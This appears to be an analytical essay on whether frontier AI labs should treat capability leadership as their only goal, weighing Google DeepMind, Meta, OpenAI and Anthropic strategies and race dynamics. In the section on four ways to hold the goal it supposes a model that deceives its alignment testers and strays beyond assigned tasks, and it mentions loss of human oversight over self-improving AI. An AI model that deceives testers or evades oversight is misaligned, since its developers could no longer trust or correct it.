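# Should a frontier AI lab pursue the capability frontier as its only strategic goal?

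## What "the frontier" is, and what it means to pursue nothing else

In artificial intelligence, "the frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds such models or is trying to. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Training these models takes a great deal of computing power ("compute") and many highly paid researchers, so every lab has to decide how much it will give up to stay among the leaders.

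In early September 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview for Google's own podcast, listed in Google's *Be in the know of what's next*, that nothing matters except being at the frontier. He had taken over the running of Google DeepMind a month before, in a reorganisation that moved its co-founder Demis Hassabis towards science and long-term strategy. Kavukcuoglu said he was 100% certain that Google would reach the frontier, but conceded, as the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported, that its models were for the moment "a little bit below the frontier".

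He was answering a charge. Some observers had concluded that Google now competed on value for money and had stopped trying seriously for the best model. They had some grounds. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, set Google's run of small, cheap Flash models against the absence of its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June. Flash models take less compute to modify, so several teams can try different ideas on them at once. They also sell. Google's models were processing about 22 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) a minute for outside developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and Google was short of compute to serve them. A company in that position can do good business without the best model in the world. By August the doubt had reached a headline, The Verge's *Does Google even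 want to win at AI?*

Pichai thought Google would need Gemini 4, a larger model then in training, to compete at the top, according to Search Engine Journal. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Kavukcuoglu then told the Financial Times that leading at the frontier was the company's top priority and that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first was its fixed aim, and he denied that Google had ever wavered (Morris 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*).

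A lab whose only goal is the capability frontier would sometimes act differently from a lab that makes the frontier its top priority, though the two commitments sound alike. To see when they would differ, we first need to know what counts as being at the frontier.

### Who is at the frontier

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable of their time and lists seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Three months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of becoming one again. Google did lose ground over that summer, but much of the disagreement comes from different standards for how close to the best a model must be.

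A little notation helps here. Let *m* be the score of the best model anyone has, on whatever measure one trusts, and let *d* be the largest gap one will tolerate. A lab whose best model scores *c* is at the frontier if

*c* ≥ *m* − *d*.

Sexton's list implies a generous *d*, while SemiAnalysis used a strict one. Kavukcuoglu's "a little bit below" also implies a strict *d*, though TechFeed points out that he didn't tie the phrase to any particular test.

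The score *c* is just as hard to define. It usually comes from a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. Journalists and labs most often cite the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. In the week of Kavukcuoglu's interview, Google's highest-ranked model on that index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tenth.

An index is an average, and someone has to choose the weights. In an invented example, model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, while model B scores 65 and 78. With equal weights, B leads 71.5 to 70. If coding counts twice, the same scores put A ahead, 73.3 to 69.3. A lab that aims at "the frontier" therefore has to decide, or let an outside firm decide, which abilities count. Kavukcuoglu, for example, called software engineering the most important domain for AI systems to succeed in.

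Tests of a single skill avoid the weighting problem, and Google did far better than tenth on DeepSWE, a test in which coding agents get brief instructions and have to modify existing software accordingly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed about 74% of the runs, with overlapping error ranges, but Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84. "A little bit below" if anything understates Google's position on this test, though it overstates its position on the index.

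Lawmakers have mostly used a third measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest rules at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor guide to who is leading because more models cross it as the field advances. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold by June 2025 and that 357 will have done so by 2030. Compute is also an input, and labs can use it badly. Google reportedly rejected several candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on the small Flash models.

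All these measures work best on models that outsiders can use, but labs also have models that the public cannot use, and some of these are stronger. Sexton notes that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their latest models to selected companies and organisations because the models were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The public frontier therefore trails the real one by a margin that only the labs know. This gap matters more as labs pursue recursive self-improvement, using AI systems to speed up the development of their successors, because a lab can profit from a model this way without selling it.

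By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public ranking with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The firm's November post *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Google had climbed from tenth to third in eleven weeks. The standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44, so Meta counts as a frontier lab if the tolerance *d* is 25 points but not if it is 10.

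### Four ways to hold the goal

A lab could mean at least four things by making the frontier its goal. They are easier to tell apart when its most capable model is unsafe or unprofitable.

Suppose a lab has just finished its strongest model, and it fails the alignment tests, which check whether it does what its developers intend. It sometimes deceives the testers and strays outside the tasks they set. The engineers want three months to repair it, but in one month a rival will launch something better than anything the lab now sells. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

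Suppose first that the frontier is the lab's **sole objective**, so that other aims matter only as far as they serve it. Its managers then judge the failed tests only by whether the failure will make the lab lose its place at the frontier. If customers would notice the deception and leave, or a regulator would withdraw the model, they fix the fault. If the fault is unlikely to surface before the next model is ready, they launch. If they care more about the real frontier than the public one, they might also keep the model private and use it to help develop its successor without fixing the fault. Such a lab may still do plenty of safety research, but only the kind that helps it lead.

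If the frontier is a **top priority**, the managers serve it first and pursue other aims for their own sake when it is not at stake. It is at stake in the month described, so they do exactly what managers with a sole objective would do. The two labs would act differently only if the competitive pressure eased. If the rival were delayed by half a year, for example, the lab with a top priority would repair its model because its managers care about having an honest one, while the lab with a sole objective would move its engineers to the next model unless the repair would help it compete.

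Decision theorists would call a strict top priority a lexicographic ordering, in which the lab ranks its options by their effect on the frontier and considers safety only to break ties. Ties are rare at a company short of compute, because any chip running a safety test could be used for training instead. A strict top priority is therefore almost the same as a sole objective. Most managers who use the phrase "top priority" probably mean that the frontier weighs heavily, but that they would still accept a short delay to fix a serious fault. The phrase doesn't specify how short or how serious, so an outsider has to look at what they do to find out.

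A **constrained objective** is a goal that the lab pursues as far as it can within limits it may not break. If one limit is that the lab won't sell a model that has failed its alignment tests, it must hold the model back even if a rival is about to release one. The rival's release date can still affect how many people the managers assign to fixing the model, or whether they sell an improved version of an older model in the meantime. Labs write such limits into safety frameworks, their published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before they continue training or release it. Two things can weaken these limits. The managers who want to launch may also have the power to lower the pass mark, in which case the limit holds only until it hurts the lab. A limit on release also does not restrict how the lab uses the model internally.

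The frontier can also be an **instrumental goal**, which a lab pursues only while it serves another goal. How such a lab would respond to the bad month depends on that other goal. A lab that wants to lead so that it can influence how the industry handles safety would undermine its case by selling a model that failed its tests. It would probably wait, though some of its staff would object that a lab in fourth place has no influence. A lab that wants profit would weigh three months of lost sales against the cost of a scandal. A lab that wants to be first to AGI might care little about the launch and a great deal about using the model internally. In all these cases, a lab can keep chasing the lead out of habit long after it stops serving the other goal, because rank is easy to check every week and influence over an industry is not.

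### A goal of rank

Under all four readings, the goal is positional, meaning that whether a lab has met it depends on where its rivals are. A lab that sets out to build a model scoring 65 can finish the job, but one that sets out to be level with the best may have to catch up again within days, because a rival can raise *m*.

In the week of the September interview, Google improved its models but still fell behind a competitor. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came three weeks after the previous Flash and was better at coding and multi-step reasoning. That same week, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index.

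If every lab's score rose by the same number of points, the labs' relative positions would not change, though customers would be better off, and perhaps hospitals and physics departments would be too. Likewise, if all the labs slowed down equally, none would lose its place. A lab that cares about absolute capability has a reason to mind such a slowdown, but one that cares only about rank does not, provided it can trust the others to slow down too.

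When a lab pursues rank, its rivals' schedules also affect its own. In the bad month described above, the rival's launch date affects how much rank the lab would lose by taking three months to repair its faulty model, even though the faults are the same whatever the date. The more completely a lab is run for its position, the more of its decisions are influenced by such losses.

How fierce the competition gets depends on how the lab states its goal. Several companies can be at the frontier together if *d* is above zero, as three arguably were in November, so rivals can share the goal Kavukcuoglu stated in September. ifeng's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reports that he gave the Financial Times an aim only one company can achieve, which is to reach AGI before anyone else. He also told the paper that nobody has yet clearly defined AGI, so there is no agreed way to tell who has won.

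### Which reading fits Kavukcuoglu

He probably did not mean the September statement literally, as a description of a sole objective. He was responding to the accusation that Google had chosen low cost over capability, and "nothing matters except the frontier" is a natural way to deny that. He was not discussing what Google would do with a model that failed a safety test.

The November interview is better evidence because he said more. The phrase "top priority" implies that there are other priorities below the frontier. Making AGI the fixed aim suggests that the frontier is partly a means to it. He also set a limit for a reason unrelated to rank. After crediting recursive self-improvement for the recent gains, he said Google would never give up human oversight completely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

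So the best fit is a top priority with one declared constraint, and that constraint is loose. A company could promise never to remove all human oversight and still remove nearly all of it, and the promise would not determine what to do in the bad month. His taste in models is also inconclusive. He was most enthusiastic about Neon, which Morris describes as a mid-range model that balances price and performance, but Neon also ranked third in the world.

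Kavukcuoglu's goal is not necessarily Google's. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Pichai made him a senior vice president who reports directly to Pichai, but without the title of DeepMind chief executive. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would keep working with Pichai on strategic and global questions about AGI. A parent company can tell one division to think only about the frontier because it has given other aims to other people, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company to do this.

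## The case for putting the frontier above everything else

Kavukcuoglu has said little about why the frontier should come first, but two company founders have said more. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and stepped down from running its parent company in 2019, has been urging Gemini's engineers since early 2025 to catch up with their rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and CEO, announced the goal of "personal superintelligence" in a public letter in July 2025 and has since been defending the expense to investors.

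None of the three has set out the whole argument, but their statements contain four claims that together make a strong case. First, every product built on AI depends on the quality of its underlying model. Second, the leading lab attracts the best researchers, as well as customers and the data they produce. Third, because AI now helps to build its own successors, a lead grows over time, and a lab that falls behind may never recover. Fourth, a large company has so many competing demands that only an overriding goal will make it reallocate chips and people fast enough.

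### Products inherit the quality of the model

If Google improves Gemini, it can improve its search engine, coding tools and cloud services at the same time, while a new feature in one of those products helps only that product. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that people move quickly to better products. Morris reports that Gemini 4 Neon set records for daily use in Antigravity, Google's coding product, and in the Gemini consumer app, though Kavukcuoglu would not give user numbers.

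Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to Meta. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that "our investments in AI are accelerating every major part of our core business". Users got better apps, advertisers got better results, and Meta's teams released features faster. He also expected the models to support new lines of business, including personal agents (assistants that carry out tasks for their users) and services for large companies. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, Meta regards its own frontier models as a lasting advantage and will not outsource them.

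A company with a weaker model can partly make up for it with a good harness, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through long tasks. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's services for outside developers, thinks this advantage lasts about 12 months. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he argues that models will take over the harness's functions. If he is right, much of the work a company puts into its harness this year will be redundant next year, though Google is still building one.

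But many products need only a good enough model, and a company can rent one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has told investors that Amazon can succeed without a frontier model. Amazon is building what he calls a frontier model anyway. His reasons, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, were lower costs, more say over what the model learns to do well, and some control over speed. A company could get all three from a model well below the best.

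Zuckerberg would answer that a company that rents its model depends on a supplier who may also be a competitor. The supplier can raise the price or withhold its best model. When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their newest models for security reasons, companies without access had to build on weaker ones.

That is a good reason for a company like Meta to own a strong model. How strong the model needs to be depends on the product. Programmers will notice a slightly better coding agent within a day, while few people would notice a slightly better model sorting their holiday photos. And a company that wants better models for its products should choose a cheaper, weaker model whenever that makes the products better, as Google arguably did with Flash. This claim therefore supports making the frontier a high priority, at least for some products, but not the only goal.

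### People, customers and data gather at the leader

A lab that gets ahead has an easier time staying ahead. Researchers like to work with the best models and with other good researchers. Customers pay for the best model, and their money buys compute for the next one. Their use also shows the lab where its model fails. For example, when programmers accept some of a coding agent's changes and reject others, the lab can use those choices as training data.

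In June 2026, rivals hired away Google's John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design modern language models use. Google's shares fell almost 7% in a day, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several more leading researchers had left for competing labs by August.

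Zuckerberg has bet heavily on concentrated talent, though he was recruiting while Meta was behind the frontier. In July 2025 he said that Meta was building an "elite, talent-dense team" under Alexandr Wang (Fortune, 2025), but on that month's earnings call he put the models that would "push the frontier" about a year away (StatementDog, *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Meta has also found a way to get data while behind, by offering its coding model Muse Spark 1.2 almost free to users who agree to share theirs, according to MBI Deep Dives.

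Researchers also don't always leave for a lab that is further ahead. Gemini's two original technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left in August to found a startup. Cai's Reuters investigation, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026), drew on seven people who knew about Gemini's development. It found that some of the people who had worked under the departing leaders were worried because Google had not told them whether they would keep their rare freedom to do research with no direct bearing on Gemini. Asked in an interview about the June departures, Hassabis said DeepMind still had the broadest research bench in the industry. A lab that pursued only the frontier would have trouble keeping such a broad group of researchers.

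Someone who shares Zuckerberg's view can answer that the leader gets the same benefits as Meta on better terms. The leader's customers pay it and also supply it with data, while Meta gives up revenue to get data. Meta can afford this because its advertising business is very profitable, but most of its smaller competitors cannot.

That answer is sound, but it makes the claim weakest for the companies whose founders are making it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argued that the race would go to whoever could afford to keep operating, rather than to whoever had the best model. Hassabis understood this when he sold DeepMind to Google, according to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby that Axios cites. Google can fall behind for a summer and still pay for its next model, but a lab without a rich parent company has more to fear from losing its customers.

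Unlike the argument from products, this one depends on a lab's rank, but it doesn't require first place. If researchers and customers spread themselves among the top three or four labs, a lab can attract enough of both by staying close to the best, and it has little reason to sacrifice everything else to close the remaining gap.

### A lead may compound

The most ambitious part of the case is recursive self-improvement, which means using models to make new models. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a model already helps Google's scientists with design, training and debugging. A lab with worse models has worse tools, so it works more slowly. Kavukcuoglu also seems to judge models by how useful they are for his own work. In an interview about Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in edited form by The Transcript Desk as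 *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he said that public launches had become less exciting and that he was focused on what he would be using the next day for his own engineering and research.

Brin has pushed this idea hardest. "Competition has accelerated immensely, and the final race to AGI is afoot," he wrote to Gemini staff in early 2025, in a memo quoted by Fortune. If the race is final, a company that loses it can't enter another. He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts, and he recommended a 60-hour working week. In another memo, in April 2026, he wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks. He apparently saw better coding tools as a step towards AI that can improve itself, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. One of Cai's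 sources said that Brin had also used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards self-improving AI.

Does self-improvement make a lead permanent? A simple model suggests that it doesn't do so alone. Let *c* be a lab's capability, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends only on how capable the lab's current model is:

d*c*/d*t* = *g*(*c*).

If better models speed up research, *g* rises with *c*. If two labs have the same *g* and one is three months behind, the follower reaches each level of *c* three months after the leader. The lag stays at three months however steeply *g* rises.

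A three-month lag leaves a follower with a smaller share of the leader's capability as progress speeds up. When capability doubles once a year, the follower has 84% of the leader's capability. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the follower has only half. That is a serious problem for a company selling against the leader, but the follower still reaches the leader's current capability three months later.

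The lead becomes irreversible only if the labs' growth curves differ or something stops the follower from completing its own. The leader might grow faster at every level because it has attracted more researchers, data and money, in which case the argument from self-improvement depends on the argument about talent and customers. Or it might reach a level at which it can shut out its rivals, for example by taking their customers so quickly that they can't pay for their next models. But a follower has advantages too, since it can hire people who know how the leader did it and skip the leader's failed experiments.

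Google's own record is some evidence against the claim. It took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, lost it almost immediately, and recovered much of the lost ground a year later. If Kavukcuoglu is right to credit recursive self-improvement for that recovery, the method also works for labs that are behind.

Brin could reply that these reversals happened while human researchers still did much of the work and took ideas with them when they changed jobs. If AI systems take over most of the research, and the leader keeps its best systems private, rivals will have less to copy. That may be right, but it is a prediction about conditions that do not yet exist, and much of the case for treating the frontier as an emergency depends on it.

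Hassabis has a different doubt, about whether models that improve themselves through text and code alone will reach AGI. He thinks intelligence has to understand the physical world, and he gives this as a reason for DeepMind's work on video models. If he is right, a lab that works only on coding could improve its models very quickly for a while and then stall. Better coding agents would presumably speed up work on video models as well, but only at a lab that had kept a video team.

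### Only an overriding goal moves a large company

Google had the money and the researchers to lead in coding but fell behind. Two of Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left areas such as coding with too few resources. Four said that Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models. DeepMind also disagreed with Google's cloud division over who should get the company's limited supply of AI chips.

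This can happen without anyone being foolish. The cloud division has customers who will pay for chips this month, the search team has to protect the company's main source of income, and the scientists have an experiment that may matter in five years. A manager who considers each request on its merits can approve them all and discover in the autumn that too little was left for the flagship model. An overriding goal prevents this by establishing in advance that the flagship model comes first.

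Zuckerberg has faced a similar choice between selling Meta's computing capacity and building AI on it. "There's just nowhere near enough compute for all the demand," he said on the July 2026 call, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. Other companies were offering to buy the capacity at a premium, but he preferred to build AI, where he expected higher margins. At a town hall in April, Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, and he has urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. When Google reorganised DeepMind in August, Pichai wrote that the company had to speed up its work and stay focused on the frontier, as quoted in 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026).

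Google's quarrel over coding shows the weakness of this claim. Gemini's project leaders were already working on the frontier model but disagreed about which abilities to build. The goal of being at the frontier doesn't determine whether to prioritize coding or video generation, where Google's executives thought the company was already at the frontier. Somebody had to choose coding, and Brin could because of who he is. He could have argued for giving coding more chips without declaring everything else unimportant. Constant urgency also wears people out, and Fortune listed staff burnout and missed deadlines among the causes of DeepMind's troubles.

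A defender of the overriding goal might answer that instructions weaken as they pass down through a large company, because every manager has other targets. If the chief executive wants the frontier to count for twice as much as it does now, saying so may change little, while saying that nothing else matters may produce roughly the intended shift. This is plausible, and it would explain much of what technology executives say. But it is only a reason to talk as if the frontier were the sole goal, and some employees will take the talk literally, perhaps including those who decide how long to test a model.

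### From a high priority to a sole objective

Suppose that all four claims are largely true. It still takes a further step to conclude that nothing else matters.

Let *W* be what a company is worth if it stays at the frontier and *L* what it is worth if it drops out for good. A decision that raises the chance of dropping out by *p* then has an expected cost of

*p*(*W* − *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that *W* is $4 trillion, *L* is $3 trillion, and delaying a launch by a month raises the chance of dropping out by one percentage point. The delay then costs $10 billion on average, so the company should wait if the month would fix a fault likely to do more than $10 billion of damage. Even if dropping out would make the company worthless, the delay would cost $40 billion, an enormous but limited sum.

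The claims about products and talent are reasons to think that *W* − *L* is large. The claim about compounding is a reason to think it is larger still, since a company that can return to the frontier in a year loses much less than one that can't. Together they justify giving the frontier great but not infinite weight, and a company that accepts them should refuse many attractive uses of its chips. They don't account for harm to people outside the company, unless the company includes that harm in its calculation.

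Only the claim about large organisations can justify making the frontier the only goal. Managers who weigh each case may always favour this month's revenue over a one-point risk of losing the frontier, and so lose it gradually. If so, a company might do better to forbid such trade-offs, even though it will sometimes get a case wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are, since skipping a profitable cloud contract is tolerable but releasing a dangerous model may not be.

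Brin comes closest to arguing that the frontier should be a lab's sole objective. Despite his spending, Zuckerberg does not treat it as the only goal. He justifies pursuing the frontier by the revenue he expects from it, and on the July 2026 call he kept open the possibility of selling compute directly. In 2025 he said his purpose was to give everyone a superintelligence "so that people can direct it towards what they value in their own lives" (quoted in AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue*), which a company could do while ranking second.

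### Why founders can hold the position more easily

Chasing the frontier costs a great deal now for a reward that nobody can estimate well. Meta reported in July 2026 that its cash flow was down 91% (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*), while Zuckerberg was writing opinion pieces about superintelligence. Morris reports that Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026, and that alarmed investors wiped almost $500 billion off its market value in one day in October.

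A hired chief executive could lose the job over figures like these, but Zuckerberg holds special shares with ten votes each and can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders together. Brin and Page have a similar arrangement at Alphabet. Founders also get more patience from staff and investors, who remember that their earlier gambles paid off. A hired manager could more safely rent data centres to the labs chasing the frontier, since the customers are already waiting and the returns are easy to calculate. He might choose this even if he privately believed that the frontier would be worth more in twenty years.

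The pattern among companies fits this reasoning. MBI Deep Dives points out that founders run almost all the companies with top-ranked models, while hired managers run Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which have none. At Alphabet, Pichai is a hired manager, but Brin, a founder with no executive title, has been influencing how Google trains its models. One of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Brin's support probably makes it easier for Pichai to keep spending when the share price falls.

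The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic are young, and young companies usually still have their founders. Microsoft and Amazon have large cloud businesses that earn money whichever lab leads, so a founder in charge of either might also have decided to sell capacity. That leaves Meta and Alphabet as the only large, older companies in which founder control could have made the difference.

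Founder control protects bad bets as well as good ones. Meta's shareholders could not stop Zuckerberg's expensive venture into virtual reality. Founders may also want to be at the frontier for reasons that other owners do not share. Brin has said that he was "spiraling" in retirement and that staying retired would have been a big mistake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*). Shareholders who would prefer a dividend can sell their shares but can't make him retire again.

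## The case for the frontier as a means to safety

Brin and Zuckerberg want the frontier mostly for what it would bring Google and Meta. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave a different reason. They thought that powerful AI was coming no matter who built it, that it could go badly wrong, and that a lab could do little about this unless it was among the leaders. They saw reaching the frontier as a means of making AI turn out well for everybody, including people who would never buy anything from the lab.

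### The founding arguments

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published its Charter in 2018. Its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter said that to influence how AGI affects society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It did not explain why, but presumably the reason is that a leading lab can decide how to build one of the strongest systems and who may use it, while an advocate without models can only try to persuade the people who have them.

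OpenAI also said in writing that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, so that the final stage of development did not become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else to succeed. Greg Brockman, its president, has said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Campaigners against OpenAI's restructuring cited that remark against the company in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

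Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a fuller argument, mainly about research. The most serious problems might arise only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how they hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Paying another company for access would not be enough, because a customer cannot retrain the model or study its inner workings. Anthropic admitted that this forced "a difficult trade-off", since its own research might speed up the technology it was worried about.

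By 2026 the two companies had moved in different directions. In *Our principles*, written as OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026) left out the Charter's claim about the cutting edge and its promise to help a rival, although the Charter is still on OpenAI's website. He stressed instead that as many people as possible should have powerful AI, and that no lab can secure a good future alone. Anthropic kept the argument but emphasized influence more than research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay mostly about legislation, Amodei (2026) recalled that he had founded Anthropic to make the risk from everyone's models lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

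### How leading might help

Constitutional AI is a good example of research that needs a strong model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a weak model can't do that well enough for its answers to be worth training on. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says more generally that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

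But this kind of research depends on how capable a model is, not on how it ranks against others. Models that were big enough for Constitutional AI in 2023 are now far behind the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A lab a few months behind can gain most of that insight. It misses only the faults that first appear in the newest models. Those faults matter a great deal because people are about to encounter them, but outsiders may soon be able to study them too. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. If other labs did the same, a safety researcher would no longer need to work for a company that builds frontier models.

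It is harder for a lab outside the frontier to influence the law. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pressing Congress for mandatory national safety rules and would support state laws until Congress acted. Legislators have good reason to listen when a company asks for rules it would have to obey.

A frontier lab's legislative proposals deserve close reading. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and often praises the company, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted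 (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). A month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. That may have been his view all along, or the criticism may have changed it, in which case people with no models of their own had some influence over a frontier lab.

Amodei's favourite mechanism is imitation by rival labs. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", once a few people have done this, those companies take more interest in the practice. This is believable, since labs compete hard for researchers, but it is his own account and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier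 Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a motive to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false idea of what researchers want. Rivals are also more likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice. Publishing a longer safety report takes some staff time, while a lab that holds back a finished model for three months could lose customers.

Another argument is that a successful lab has more money to spend on safety. Altman promised that OpenAI would use a significant part of its Foundation's resources to make society more resilient to AI. The Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, owns part of the company, so it can spend more if the company does well. But investors and employees also gain when the company does well, and they may prefer speed. In *Anthropic*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic's 2023 statement never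 discussed this problem. He wrote that founders, funders and staff would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification.

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which ought to increase the pressure, though there is a little evidence to the contrary. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the November morning when Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model. Investors may have decided that caution would help sales, or that the delay was too short to matter.

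### If every lab reasons this way

Suppose a group of researchers worry that the leading lab is careless. They start a careful lab and, to have any influence, they push it to the frontier. The first lab now has a new competitor and less time for precautions. Another group decides that neither lab is careful enough and starts a third. All these researchers can sincerely care about safety and regret the race, and still speed it up by starting new labs.

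In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computation and data. They then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. OpenAI had been founded to make AGI safe, and they left it to found another lab with the same aim. By November 2026, the two companies held the top two places in the public ranking. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* credits the company's progress with helping to bring about "vibrant competition" and new safety work elsewhere, and presents both as achievements. In April, Brin told Google's engineers that they had to catch up with Anthropic.

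Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the influence is worth the acceleration, and that a leader can do more to get other labs to improve. He also concedes that a company can have some of this influence without leading, a point Mowshowitz seized on. If a lab can set a good example from second place, it needs another reason to try for first.

The usual reply is that other labs would keep racing if the careful lab stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

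We can test this reply by asking what one lab's absence would change. In an invented case, five labs are racing and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of roughly 10%. A careful sixth lab with a 1% risk joins, raising the total to about 11%, even though it is half as risky as any of its rivals. To reduce the total, it must change what the others do, either by driving one of them out, which would bring the total down to 9%, or by lowering their risks. With five rivals, it must lower each one's risk by more than 0.2 percentage points on average, after subtracting any risk it adds by hurrying them. So a lab can't justify its place at the frontier by its own good conduct. The case depends on its effect on other labs, which is the part that Anthropic has documented least.

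Leaving the race would not simply undo the effects of joining it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its researchers would go to work for its rivals, and its customers would buy from those rivals instead. The people who say the race would continue are probably right about that.

Twice, Anthropic held back and OpenAI went ahead. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to release Claude once it was no longer so far ahead of what was publicly available. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, but it may have delayed the start by some months. In early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits that it would not give up, and OpenAI's Altman made a deal with the Pentagon the same week. Yet according to Frontier Voices, a website that collects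 statements by people in the industry, he accepted terms that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms available to the next company, even though it did not leave the Pentagon without an AI supplier.

Both episodes support the claim that others will step in, but not Anthropic's further claim that the most careless developers would set the pace. If Anthropic had stopped in late November 2026, the lead would have passed to OpenAI, which had shelved a model two months earlier because it did badly in alignment tests. Anthropic may think that OpenAI's protections are worse than its own, but its argument is weaker whenever no reckless company is close to the front.

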